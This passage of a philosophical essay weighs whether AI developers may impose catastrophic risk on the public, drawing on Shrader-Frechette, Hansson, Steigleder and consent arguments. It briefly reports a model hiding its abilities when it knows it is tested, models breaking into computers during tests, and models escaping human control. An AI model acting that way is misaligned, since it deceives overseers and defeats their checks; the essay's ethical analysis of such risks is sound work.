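With *p* at 2%, the total risk is about 18% after ten releases and about 51% after 35, the point at which humanity's odds of survival fell below one half in Häggström's warning. Several companies releasing new versions could easily reach that number. Aaronson's limit was a total for continued AI development, so anyone who allows 2% for every model accepts much more risk than he did. Keeping the total for 35 releases to 2% would limit each release to a risk of about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

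Independence is a strong assumption. The calculation needs only that each release carries a 2% risk given that all the earlier ones have gone well, but even that would be false if a single unknown fact determined whether every model was safe. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the methods all developers use to control their models are fatally flawed, and that the flaw would appear at the first release. If the first release goes well, the others are safe, so the total risk remains 2% however many models follow. In an intermediate case, either every release carries a 4% risk or none carries any, with equal probability. The first release then has an average risk of 2%, but the total risk after 35 releases is about 38%, because each success makes it more likely that the releases are harmless.

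Developers share methods and learn from one another's mistakes, so some correlation is likely, and a long run of safe releases should be some evidence that the next one will be safe. But that evidence is weaker if the models keep changing. A bridge that has carried a thousand cars can probably carry another car, but it may not be able to carry a tank. Häggström argued in 2025 that safety tests had appeared to work mostly because no model had yet been capable enough to seriously challenge them. A model that understood it was being tested could hide its abilities. On this view, the risk could rise from one release to the next even as the record of safe releases grew longer.

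The estimates may also be wrong in the same direction. Shrader-Frechette describes a study of nuclear reactor safety in which thirty experts estimated how often sixty components would fail. The highest estimate for a component was, on average, more than 160,000 times the lowest, and experts who were pessimistic about one component tended to be pessimistic about the others. Researchers later compared the study's figures for seven reactor subsystems with operating experience, and every observed value fell outside the study's 90% certainty range. If developers underestimate the danger of one model, they will probably underestimate the next one for the same reasons. If a risk estimated at 2% per release were really 5%, the total risk over 35 independent releases would be 83%.

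The 51% figure is therefore not a forecast, but the calculation does show that a limit per release means little without a limit on the total. Each company could respect its own limit while the companies together exceeded any level the public would accept. A total limit should be easier to maintain for AI than for chemicals, since there are only a few frontier developers but thousands of industrial substances. Somebody would still have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies, and none of those companies has the authority to do it.

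### People in other countries

Any body that kept a national total would also have to decide whose risk to count. Shrader-Frechette uses the term "isolationist strategy" for treating duties at home as separate from duties to people abroad, so that a company need only obey the rules of the country receiving its technology. She describes an asbestos firm, Amatex, that closed its plants in the United States and opened others just across the Mexican border. Mexico had no rules protecting workers from asbestos, and the workers wore no respirators. Waste from the factories lay on the road that children walked to school.

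Defenders of such transfers argue that they bring economic progress. She replies that this sacrifices some people for the good of a majority, which the principle of equality was supposed to prevent. A more careful defence is that the workers gain, because a dangerous job is better than no job. She answers that some harms are unacceptable whatever the benefit, and that the benefits are often smaller than companies suggest. Chemical firms defended exports of banned pesticides as a way to feed the hungry, but between 50% and 70% of pesticides in poor countries were used on crops for export. Defenders also claim that the workers consented, but many had no more choice than the Appalachian miners.

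Safety standards could still differ between countries. If equal protection takes account of people's different needs, a country where malaria kills many children could reasonably accept a pesticide that a richer country bans. But on her own principle, the exporter has to make that case, and showing that local law allows the pesticide is not enough.

She takes the last defence more seriously. A company that adopts safer technology on its own may lose its business to less careful competitors, and morality does not require heroic sacrifice. AI developers can similarly argue that if they slow down, a rival will build the same system anyway. She largely accepts the companies' defence as a description of what they will do, and concludes that governments and citizens have to change the conditions under which they compete. People in rich countries have a duty to help because they are able to, and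 because they have benefited from cheap goods whose production harmed other people's health. She limits the duty to what ordinary people can do without risking their own security, and thinks political pressure and boycotts will achieve more than individual sacrifice.

Applied to AI, her argument implies that citizens of countries with frontier developers have a special responsibility. They can press their governments to regulate those companies, and many of them benefit from the companies' taxes, jobs and products. People elsewhere face the same risk of a global catastrophe but can't vote for the legislators who might reduce it. Their own governments are also less able to protect them than Mexico's was. Mexico could have refused or regulated the asbestos plants, but a country that banned every foreign chatbot would still be exposed to a catastrophe that began in another country's data centre.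 The isolationist strategy therefore doesn't protect against this risk, because it relies on the receiving country's rules.

Shrader-Frechette also appeals to self-interest. Pesticides that American companies sold abroad came back on imported food, and over 15% of beans from Mexico exceeded US residue limits. This argument is stronger for a global AI catastrophe, since the people who built the system would die with everyone else. It is weaker for lesser harms, because a developer might have much less reason to find out whether its model gives dangerous advice in a language that few of its paying customers speak.

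### What equality costs in lives

Economists object that equal protection saves fewer lives than the same budget could. A government with limited money saves the most people by spending each dollar where it prevents the most deaths, which means making the cost of saving one more life the same in every programme. Shrader-Frechette reports one comparison in which US safety rules before 1982 assumed spending of $30,000 for each car passenger saved and $5 million for each steelworker. The money that saved one steelworker could have saved about 167 passengers. Anyone who defends the spending on steelworkers as equal protection has to explain how it was equal for the passengers who died.

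She replies, in part, that equal spending per life saved doesn't produce equal protection. People may also have different claims on public money. In her 1986 chapter answering risk analysts such as Chauncey Starr and David Okrent, she argues that, other things being equal, a government owes more protection to people who have less control over their own safety. A driver can slow down or wear a seat belt, but the neighbours of a chemical plant can do little about a leak, and people exposed to an AI catastrophe can do even less.

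She also denies that efficiency benefits everyone in the long run. She notes that over 35 years of growth in the United States, the richest and poorest fifths of Americans kept about the same relative shares of wealth. This weakens the economists' case less than she suggests, because she grants that the standard of living rose in absolute terms. If the poorest people also became richer and safer, they had some reason to welcome the growth even without a larger share. Her objection is stronger for people who bore extra risk and saw little of the benefit.

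She wants to keep cost-benefit analysis despite these criticisms. She thinks its faults do not justify abandoning it without something better, and the usual alternatives, intuition and open discussion, make it easier to hide bribery and ignorance. The public can examine an explicit calculation. She imagines a new airport whose benefits exceed its costs by $1 million a year before anyone counts noise, congestion and extra deaths. If these harms are equivalent to a loss of $20 a year for each of 50,000 nearby families, the surplus disappears. The $20 is hypothetical, but residents can argue more easily about whether it is too low than about the airport as a whole.

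She proposes weighting the calculation ethically. Analysts would give a risk extra weight if the people exposed had not clearly consented to it, if it added to other dangers they already faced, or if a potentially catastrophic technology endangered its consumers more than its producers. Different interest groups would prepare rival analyses with different weights, and the public or its representatives would choose among them. The economists Allen Kneese, Shaul Ben-David and William Schulze tried something similar with nuclear power. It failed when they maximised total welfare, but when they gave priority to the worst-off person, the result depended on how they valued compensation and the welfare of future generations.

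Weights only partly answer the economists' objection. In the steel case, a steelworker's life would have to count for more than 167 passengers' lives to justify the spending, and it is hard to think of a difference in consent or control that would warrant such a weight. If the ratio were two or three to one, a modest weight could reverse the result, and everyone could see how many more lives would be lost for the sake of equality. For an AI release, the analysis would also depend on a probability of catastrophe that nobody knows, and changing that number could easily affect the result more than changing any weight.

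She suggests that analysts could rule out violations of rights by giving them a value of minus infinity. This works for a policy certain to violate a right, but it fails for risks. Even a probability of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so crossing the street would be ruled out just as strictly as releasing a dangerous model. A very large finite weight avoids this absurdity, but it means that a sufficiently large benefit could outweigh the right.

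Leaving the choice of weights to a vote could also undermine equal protection, the principle the weights are supposed to serve. That principle exists partly to stop a majority from shifting danger onto a minority, and a majority could do that by choosing the analysis that gives the minority's risks the least weight. She would need to require some minimum protection before the vote, as she does with environmental standards in local negotiations. For AI, a vote held only in the countries where the developers are based would leave most of the people at risk with no influence on the weights.

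## Hansson's rule: a fair system of risks that benefits each person exposed

A majority that votes to put other people in danger still has to justify the danger to them. Sven Ove Hansson's rule for acceptable risk sets out what the majority would have to show. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson reaches the rule in five steps, rejecting four simpler versions because each has a clear counterexample.

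### The exemption problem

Like Steigleder, Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by other people. If the right had no exceptions, nobody could drive through a town where anyone else lived. Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012), in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, call this the problem of paralysis. Hansson uses the term "exemption problem" for the question of when the right is overridden.

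Hansson uses an argument from Nozick to reject the view that the right lapses whenever the probability of harm is small enough. In the natural rights tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so no harm is too small to count. Hansson thinks the tradition has no better basis for setting a minimum probability. A philosopher could still choose a limit, but would have to justify it on grounds outside the theory of rights. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) looks for a solution in the concept of risk instead, and distinguishes risk as a matter of probability from risk as a matter of what would normally happen.

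Hansson adds that a good enough reason overrides the right without cancelling it. Someone who breaks a shop window to reach a fire extinguisher does nothing wrong, but the shopkeeper may still have a claim to a new window. Similarly, if others permissibly expose a person to a risk, that person may still have some claim against them, possibly to compensation.

He also thinks many disputes about technology are partly about whether to discuss the noun "risk" or the verb "to risk". Supporters of nuclear power stressed how small the risk was, while opponents objected to the act of risking a calamity, however improbable. An AI developer who answers critics by citing a low probability of disaster is likewise addressing the size of the risk and not the act of risking disaster.

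### One repairman or ten thousand neighbours

Standard risk analysis deals only with the noun "risk". Hansson uses the example of a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory to show what this leaves out. Only one available repairman knows how to fix the leak. If the factory sends him in immediately, he has a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job. The factory could instead let the gas out, which would put the repairman in no particular danger but give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 probability of dying from its toxic effects.

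Sending the repairman: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 expected deaths

Releasing the gas: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 expected deaths

Anyone who maximises expected utility, and so minimises expected deaths, must send the repairman in. Hansson accepts that this is also a fairly safe way to keep the actual number of deaths down. But he argues that a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would infringe his rights and be unfair to expose him to 900 times the risk of any neighbour.

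Many people would still send the repairman, since releasing the gas would almost certainly kill several neighbours, who have rights too. The case suggests that the two totals aren't enough to make the decision, though it doesn't prove that the factory should spare him. The decision also requires knowing, for example, whether he volunteered and whether he took the job knowing that it included emergencies like this.

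### The five rules

Hansson's first rule is that a person may be put at risk only if a benefit outweighs the risk. This is close to ordinary risk-benefit analysis and has the same fault, since the benefit can go to somebody else. Hansson imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic value to the whole population exceeds the total harm to health. The people who live beside the factory bear all of that harm and get only a small part of that value.

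The second rule requires the benefit to go to the person at risk. This protects the factory's neighbours but forbids far too much. A resident of Stockholm gains nothing when a particular stranger drives across the city, yet the stranger's car could hit her and its exhaust is bad for her lungs. She could use the rule to stop all car traffic, and other people could use it to stop almost every other technology.

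The third rule permits traffic by allowing reciprocal arrangements. A risk is acceptable if it benefits the person exposed, or if it belongs to a system in which several people are exposed to the same risk and her benefits from the system outweigh it. For example, she accepts the risk of other people's driving and may drive herself. Hansson objects that this lets people trade "apples for apples, but not apples for pears". Suppose one factory makes product A and endangers a neighbour who uses only product B, while a distant factory makes product B and endangers a neighbour who uses only product A. Both neighbours might gain from both factories, but the third rule forbids the exchange because they do not share the same risk.

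The fourth rule requires only that the risk belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Hansson then describes a society in which the upper class leads a protected life and the lower class does all the dangerous work. Members of the lower class are slightly better off than they would be outside society, so the fourth rule permits this arrangement.

The fifth rule adds fairness. A person may be put at risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" from which she benefits. The lower class can now demand a fair share of the benefits, not just some benefit. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says it needs further specification. Even so, under this rule the imposer must explain to Ms Smith why it is acceptable to expose her, whereas standard risk analysis requires showing only that the risk is worth taking overall.

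### The 2013 version

Hansson expanded the rule in his 2013 book *The Ethics of Risk*. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019) quote the new wording in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*. First, the exposure must be part of a "persistently justice-seeking social practice of risk-taking" that works to the person's advantage, and she must in fact accept the practice by using its advantages. Second, she must have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in a similar position could have without losing the social benefits that justify the exposure.

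The requirement of justice is now milder, because Hansson no longer asks that the system already be equitable, partly because nobody knows exactly what a perfectly just distribution of risks would be. A practice meets this requirement if it keeps working towards justice, and especially if it tries to limit the risks of people who are already disadvantaged. But the conditions on acceptance and influence make the rule stricter. A benevolent dictator who distributed risks fairly would have satisfied the 2004 rule but would fail this one, because the dictator's subjects have no influence. Hansson also does not let each person dictate the terms of her own exposure, since that would prevent social practices from existing.

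Rogers and colleagues could not find a detailed application of these criteria, so they applied them to three kinds of preventive healthcare. All three can lead to overdiagnosis, in which a diagnosis does a patient more harm than good, often because the disease would never have progressed. They asked whether each kind aimed at justice, benefited individuals, was accepted by them and gave them equal influence.

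An ideal, publicly funded breast screening programme passed the justice test, but many women knew too little about overdiagnosis to count as accepting that risk, and experts had designed the programme without them. A commercial genome-testing service failed on justice and influence, and its results on the other two questions were unclear. A guideline that lowered the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure failed on all four. About 80% of the people it newly labelled as patients would see no reduction in heart disease, while roughly 9% would benefit overall.

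None of the three practices passed. That could mean the practices are unjustified, the conclusion Rogers and colleagues lean towards, or that the criteria are too strict. They note that Hansson says little about whether a practice has to meet every criterion, or meet each one completely. They also point out that citizens have few formal ways to influence traffic rules, although driving is Hansson's own example of an acceptable practice. If driving is acceptable, then a practice can be acceptable while meeting some criteria only partly.

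### A few developers and everyone else

Driving looks like a poor model for advanced AI. Most drivers both endanger others and are endangered by them, and the rules that let strangers drive let them drive too. The executives of a frontier developer share the risk of a global catastrophe with the rest of humanity, but almost nobody else could train a frontier model in return, even with a legal right to start a competing company.

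*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes the difference in the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's terms: someone who uses AI to make decisions takes a risk, while the people affected by those decisions face a danger.

Some AI products do fit into an existing exchange of risks and benefits. Douglas and colleagues discuss self-driving taxis, which endanger pedestrians and cyclists but operate in a traffic system with road rules, regulators and insurers. A pedestrian endangered by these taxis may also ride in them. A subsistence farmer who will never use a chatbot has no comparable exchange with its developer.

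If the farmer gained nothing from AI, the lack of reciprocity would be decisive under Hansson's third rule. It is not decisive under the fifth, because people can belong to an acceptable system without endangering anyone. For example, a person too ill to leave home puts hardly anyone at risk, but she benefits from traffic because it includes ambulances and deliveries. The developer's case therefore depends on whether the farmer benefits from AI and gets a fair share of the benefits.

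### Advantage compared with what

Whether a system works to someone's advantage depends on what her life would be like without it. In the two-class society, Hansson compares the lower class with people living outside society, an alternative so bad that almost any system would be better. Defenders of AI could choose a similarly convenient comparison. The invented figures below illustrate this with one woman's chance of dying in the next ten years, from disease or in an AI catastrophe.

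| Policy | Death from disease | AI catastrophe | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new AI | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Slow development | 3.5% | 0.1% | about 3.6% |
| Fast development | 3% | 1% | about 4% |

Fast development benefits her compared with no new AI, but it makes her more likely to die than slow development would. Hansson's wording is compatible with either comparison. The best available alternative seems the fairer baseline, because otherwise a company could add any avoidable danger to a sufficiently useful product and still claim that its customers benefited overall.

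The available alternatives depend on who is choosing. A developer may be right that it cannot slow AI development alone, because its rivals would carry on, but governments acting together might be able to. The woman in the example could then have no good complaint against one company for failing to slow the industry, but a very good one against the governments that could have.

The figures also differ from person to person. A man of eighty with cancer might accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for a better chance of a cure. A healthy child is unlikely to die from disease in the next ten years, so over that period the child would bear nearly the same added risk for almost no medical benefit. Counting diseases the child might avoid later in life would increase the benefit, but the child also has more years to lose. Since Hansson's rule applies to each person separately, the old man's large gain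 cannot make up for the child's loss.

### Fair shares

Even if AI benefited everyone, the distribution could resemble Hansson's two-class society. Saeri and colleagues' panel estimated an 18% chance that concentrated power and unfairly distributed benefits from AI would have catastrophic effects by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. One expert wrote that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the concentration hard to reverse. The panel considered suppliers of computing power and data only minimally vulnerable to most AI risks. It rated developers moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly because of lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage rather than direct harm.

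The 2004 rule does not define a fair share. If shares should match exposure, a risk of extinction that falls equally on everyone would require dividing the gains equally, which no developer offers. Developers can reply that the work and money they contribute also deserve a return. A more modest rule would require AI to bring substantial benefits to everyone exposed, including people in poor countries who cannot pay for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an equitable system could be required to remove or compensate for social inequalities caused by disease and disability. A developer whose models led to new treatments would have a better case under this standard if the treatments reached people who could not afford them.

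The 2013 wording is easier to meet because a practice only has to seek justice, so good intentions could be enough for developers to meet it. Rogers and colleagues would not count a genome-testing company as justice-seeking if it focused on profit and customer demand with little concern for vulnerable people. A similar AI company would also fail, but the wider practice might still qualify if governments taxed the profits and used the revenue to help those who had gained least.

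### Acceptance and influence

Hansson treats people who use a practice's advantages as having accepted the practice. People who use a chatbot every day have arguably accepted some of its risks, such as wrong answers, but it is much less clear that they have accepted the risk that its developer's next model will escape human control. Rogers and colleagues similarly argue that high attendance at breast screening is poor evidence that women accept a risk most of them have not heard of. They add that people's tolerance of a system with no alternative is weak evidence of what they would choose if they had one.

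People who refuse to use AI create a difficulty for the rule. They do not use the practice's advantages, so on a strict reading nobody may expose them to its risks. But no developer can exempt them from a global catastrophe, so a single person could make the whole practice unacceptable by refusing to use AI. Hansson rejected unanimous consent because it would give everyone this kind of veto. He could avoid the veto here by counting indirect advantages, such as a medicine that AI helped to discover, but then people could accept a risk without knowing it.

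The condition on influence is harder for AI developers to satisfy. Someone like Altman runs the same risk of dying in an AI catastrophe as the farmer and everyone else, but he has vastly more influence over that risk. Developers could argue that the benefits of AI would disappear if eight billion people had a say in every design decision. That is a good reason to leave technical choices to engineers, but giving the public a say in how much danger is acceptable would not obviously eliminate the benefits.

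Rogers and colleagues object that a practice could meet this condition by giving no one a say. This seems to overlook Hansson's requirement that people have as much influence as everyone could have without losing the benefits. A practice that gives no one a say meets that requirement only if any public influence would destroy the benefits. Rogers and colleagues raise a more convincing practical worry that citizens' juries and similar methods take a lot of time and money, and no healthcare system has contemplated using them for all of its decisions.

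The public's influence could also decline as AI improves. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is widely spread today partly because economies and states need people's labour and cooperation. Strikes, consumer choices and even votes may become less effective if AI can replace these. A practice that met Hansson's condition at first could then stop meeting it, even if nobody decided to reduce the public's influence.

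### Hiding one risk inside a good system

Someone who wants to justify a risk can call it part of a larger system that is good on balance. Rogers and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on where they drew the system's boundary. Healthcare as a whole clearly benefits people, but the blood pressure guideline probably does not benefit most of those it newly labels as ill. A developer could count a dangerous new model as part of "AI", point to the value of translation software and medical research, and conclude that nobody has grounds for complaint.

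Hansson recommends weighing risks and benefits within sectors such as transport or healthcare, because nobody could trace all the exchanges in a whole society. Many exchanges can still go unnoticed within a sector. But dividing a sector too finely brings back the problem with the second rule, because one stranger's drive across Stockholm doesn't benefit the other residents.

A better criterion is whether the benefits depend on the risk. Traffic as people know it could not exist without some danger from moving cars, but it could exist without drunk drivers. In the intrusion cases, testing whether models can break into computers may help to make everyone safer, including the organisations that the models attacked. But the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests was a mistake that contributed nothing to their purpose, so the value of testing cannot justify the risk it created. For a new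 frontier model, the criterion would be whether people could get most of the same benefits from existing models, or from the new one after a longer period of safety work.

### Who decides what is good for her

The 2004 rule also leaves open who judges whether a system works to a person's advantage. A developer could sincerely conclude that its new model benefits everybody, based on its own estimate of the danger and its own idea of what people want. Hansson gives a reason why outsiders can rationally distrust an expert's exact figure: experts sometimes make mistakes, and for people who cannot check their work, the possibility of a mistake may be the largest part of the risk.

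The developer also has a stake in the answer. Saeri and colleagues explain that a company that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while society gets most of the benefit. They describe this as a moral hazard, meaning that those who control a risk do not bear all of its consequences. Even an honest company in that position could be inclined to believe the estimate that lets it continue.

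Letting each person exposed to the risk judge for themselves would avoid this conflict of interest, but people can be wrong about what benefits them. They are more likely to be wrong about facts, such as the chance that a safety method will fail, than about how much danger they would accept for a longer life. An independent body could assess the facts, and the public or its legitimate representatives could decide what the benefits are worth. The 2013 condition on influence gives some support to this arrangement, though Hansson's rule does not describe such a body.

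### Disasters that do not average out

Minimising expected deaths works well when accidents are common. Hansson supposes that a region would have 400 road deaths a year with optional seat belts and 300 with compulsory ones. Compulsory belts would save about 100 lives every year, because random variations largely cancel out over so many accidents. The argument is weaker for rare events. Someone who must choose once between a 0.1 probability of one death and a 0.001 probability of fifty deaths cannot know which choice will cause fewer deaths, even though the second has half the expected deaths. Applying one policy to many such decisions restores some of the averaging, but Hansson points out that no set of decisions is large enough to average out a nuclear war. The same is true of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone.

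This is an argument against expected utility, but it is also a problem for Hansson's own rule. Traffic benefits a person on thousands of separate trips, and most people live to enjoy the benefits. If AI carries a risk of extinction, its advantage to a person is partly a gamble on a single event, and the rule includes no method for weighing the good outcome against the bad one. Multiplying each person's gains and losses by their probabilities would bring back expected utility. This would avoid trading one person's life for another person's profit, but it would still rely on an average that nobody will experience.

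The rule also assumes that a society can correct its mistakes. Through a justice-seeking practice, it can notice that it has put too much risk on one group, change course, and help the people it has harmed, but nobody would be left to do this after an extinction. Hansson's rule sets no ceiling on catastrophic risk, so a person with enough to gain could in principle have an advantage at almost any level of danger. One remedy is to add such a ceiling to the requirement of personal advantage. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

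### Steigleder's alternative

Steigleder, whose two principles balance a right not to be put at risk with a right to act, doubts that reciprocity can justify even driving, because some pedestrians and cyclists never drive. It is also hard to tell whether the different risks that people impose on one another even out across a whole society. Hansson can answer the first objection, because a pedestrian may benefit from other people's driving. He has no comparable answer to the second, which is stronger against a system that covers the whole world.

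Steigleder instead sorts risks by asking whether a general ban or a general permission would damage people's rights more. He calls a risk an F-risk, or risk to freedom, if banning it would too severely restrict the people whose actions create it, and he holds that people may generally impose such risks. Every other risk is a W-risk, or risk to well-being, which nobody may impose without a special justification.

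Many F-risks are unlikely to cause harm if people take precautions, and any harm would be mild or almost fully compensable. In Steigleder's example, a woman may read a borrowed book over coffee if she is careful and could buy another copy, but not if the book is a first edition signed for the owner's grandfather. Other F-risks could kill or badly injure someone, but the person acting can control them well enough to be sufficiently certain that they will not. Steigleder includes careful driving in this group, though he admits that this is controversial. A chatbot's wrong answer about a recipe might be an F-risk, but a wrong answer about a child's medicine probably is not.

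An AI developer could try to use the example of driving and insist that its model is under control. Steigleder's definition rules this out, because a risk that appears controllable is still a W-risk if it would affect a great many people. He recognises three reasons that can justify a W-risk:

- **Consensus.** The people affected have directly, voluntarily and knowingly agreed.
- **Priority of rights.** More fundamental rights can take precedence in an emergency. A very good chance of saving many people might justify a smaller risk of severe harm to others, but this cannot justify a practice that permanently endangers some people to help others.
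- **Normative inevitability.** A continuing practice may impose risks if it prevents greater ones that people can prevent only by accepting some risk. Criminal courts sometimes convict innocent people, but they protect everyone's rights, provided they take precautions against such errors.

The third reason has further conditions. Each exposed person's rights must be better protected with the practice than without it, and society must insure those who are harmed. People who benefit more should pay more towards the insurance, and the worst-off should have a chance to leave their position. Risks need not be equal if greater equality would leave everyone's rights less well protected.

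For advanced AI, there is no consensus, and a company that regularly releases new models is not responding to a single emergency. That leaves normative inevitability, which is close to Aaronson's case for tolerating some risk of extinction. A developer would have to identify a greater danger, show that its AI would reduce that danger, and show that no safer method would do. This is more demanding than showing that AI benefits everyone, and it largely settles the question of the baseline, since an avoidable risk is not inevitable. Entertainment and convenience would count for little, but wealth could count for more because Steigleder thinks the growth of market economies helps them protect people's rights.

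Steigleder concedes that his criterion is hard to apply and easy to abuse, and powerful companies have often described their products as inevitable. His insurance requirement is of limited use against a disaster that could leave nobody to insure. For catastrophic risks he advises special precaution and prefers measures that are too strong to ones that are too weak, unless the measures themselves carry a catastrophic risk. Because of this exception, his advice would not settle whether to stop developing AI if stopping left humanity exposed to another catastrophe that AI could have prevented.

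## Why billions of people cannot each be given a veto

Steigleder's first justification for a dangerous practice was the direct, voluntary and informed agreement of the people affected. No developer of advanced AI has that agreement, and some critics think this alone makes the work wrong. In an interview published in December 2025, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that the heads of AI companies are "playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, without our permission", according to TeamDay's summary, *Stuart Russell*. Two months later he told a news agency that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies do this (Fortune, 2026). Tristan Harris, another critic of the industry, objected in The Diary Of CEO's *AI Expert* that the public never consented to having six people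 decide.

### The argument premise by premise

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that prominent researchers consider it "an impermissible imposition" to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, without the explicit consent of humanity. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Building superintelligence would expose everyone alive to a serious risk of death.
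2. Nobody may expose another person to a serious risk of death without that person's consent.
3. Almost nobody has consented to the risk from superintelligence.
4. Therefore, nobody may build it.

According to TeamDay, Russell supports the premise about danger by citing industry leaders who put the risk of extinction at 25% (Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic) and 30% (Elon Musk). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it above 99%, but explains in The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast interview, that he uses this number to express his belief that nobody can control a superintelligence. These are personal judgements, and someone who thinks the danger is negligible can reject the argument at its first step. The premise that almost nobody has consented is much harder to deny. Some people have publicly refused, including more than 133,000 who have signed a statement calling for international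 action against uncontrolled development, by Rost's count.

The remaining premise, that each person must consent, is stronger than most of these critics need. Rost attributes the consent argument to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is already an argument from danger, and to an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Rost's bibliography gives the essay a subtitle that equates superintelligence without humanity's consent with theft, but the essay has a different subtitle and makes a milder demand. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants "humanity as a whole" to make such an irreversible decision, and calls it deeply wrong that nearly everyone is sidelined. He is asking for a joint decision, which could go against some people's wishes. Harris's complaint is also about who decides.

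Yampolskiy argues that people cannot predict what a superintelligence would do and so cannot check that it is safe. His argument could support a more radical claim, that nobody is able to consent to the risk. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, treats the ability to take in the relevant information as a precondition of informed consent, and here that information would not exist. But ignorance alone does not rule out consent, since the first volunteers for a new drug can consent without knowing how it will affect them. The greater obstacle to consent is that nothing would limit the danger from a superintelligence.

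### From one patient to everyone

Informed consent lets a single non-expert veto a treatment against the will of many expert physicians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out. This is tolerable because one patient's refusal normally leaves other patients free to accept the same treatment. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since medicine typically deals with one patient at a time.

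If every imposed risk required the consent of everyone it might harm, one person's refusal could block a technology for everybody. A pilot would need permission from everyone living under the route, as Saner (1982) observes in *Imposed Risk Controversies*, and lighting a fire might require the consent of a whole town. Hansson (2006) made this objection to writers who wanted to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering and land use. He argued that consent includes the power to refuse, and that nobody can realistically give that power to every person an engineering project affects.

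Giving everyone a veto can also leave every option forbidden, including doing nothing. In Hansson's example of the leaking factory, the repairman could veto being sent in, and the neighbours could veto the release of the gas. Both refusals would be reasonable, but the leak would continue.

Hansson had two further objections. One is that nobody can say precisely who belongs to the affected group, which was also the problem in the intrusion cases. The other, which he considered the most important, is that under informed consent, people can only accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help work out the alternatives. A worldwide yes-or-no vote on GPT-5 would have had this fault even if everyone had taken part, because nobody could have voted for a slower schedule or a less general system. Hansson did think informed consent could govern a company's dealings with individual customers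 and employees. One person can refuse to use a chatbot without stopping anyone else from using it.

Häggström applies the dilemma to AI. If everyone has a veto, technological progress stops. If people have anything less, some of them face the risk without having agreed to it, and Hansson would not call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical concept of informed consent fits AI poorly, but he thinks the companies still need collective consent through democratic procedures. They would need it even if no catastrophe followed, he argues, because success would upend every part of the labour market.

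### Power in proportion to what is at stake

The philosopher Jukka Varelius, whom Häggström also cites, defends a form of collective informed consent. He thinks a veto is appropriate for some group decisions, and that in others each person should have as much power over the decision as her interest in it warrants. For example, a landowner could not refuse to let other people use land that meant nothing to her if they needed it to survive, but she would have a far stronger claim if she needed it too.

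This is a sensible way to divide power over a local project, where some people could lose their homes and others only a view. But nearly everyone would have the same thing to lose in an AI catastrophe, so everyone would have a roughly equal say, and Altman would have no more say than a subsistence farmer. Some people who are ill would also have their lives at stake if AI were held back, because it might lead to a cure. Varelius's principle does not obviously give a cancer patient more power than a healthy person, since either could die as a result of the decision.

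But a person who loses such a vote has not consented, however fairly the organisers weighted it. A contributor to an online discussion, *Risks and impositions*, imagines a majority that badly wants to reach the Moon and forces a randomly chosen person into the rocket. Varelius's scheme could protect the unwilling astronaut, whose life is worth more than the majority's prestige. It offers less protection to someone outvoted on superintelligence, because the majority are risking their own lives too. The scheme is best understood as a rule for fair collective decisions, and it does not answer Hansson's point about the right to opt out.

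### A veto over a few projects only

The objection that vetoes would halt ordinary life is persuasive for driving and flying, but much less so for superintelligence, which nobody yet depends on. A critic could therefore limit the veto to a few projects that might kill everyone. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence but would allow narrow systems, such as a model that only folds proteins. He thinks such systems could bring most of the economic and medical benefits. Aguirre would cap the computation that goes into any one AI system, and expects that only a handful of companies would have to comply. He concedes that better algorithms could eventually make such a cap irrelevant. If that happened, many more people could build dangerous systems, and a veto would have to reach further into ordinary life.

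A limited veto needs a risk threshold. Without one, people could veto anything, because even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global disaster. Häggström's example is the wrong turn in Sarajevo that helped start the First World War. Saner suggests a threshold for risks that cross from one person's property to another's. He starts with a lifetime risk of serious injury of about 1 in 10,000, which he considers a grey area between trivial and serious, and converts it to about 1 in 1 million a year. Under his proposal, a person could stop an activity that exposed her to a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 or more, but would have no remedy if the risk was 1 in 10 million or less. Between those levels, the parties should compromise.

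By this standard, the risks that critics of AI have in mind are far too high. If Aaronson's 2% were spread over ten years, each person would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 500, which is 200 times the level at which Saner would let one objector stop the activity. Häggström's hypothetical model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone falls in the range for compromise, but ten such releases in a year would reach the limit. Saner was thinking of reservoirs, explosives and badly built towers, whose risks an engineer or an insurer could estimate. With AI, the parties would disagree about whether the threshold applied at all. Häggström notes that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report described the model as "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. Someone would have to decide whether "probably"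 was enough assurance. Häggström puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right for a risk that only the developer can measure.

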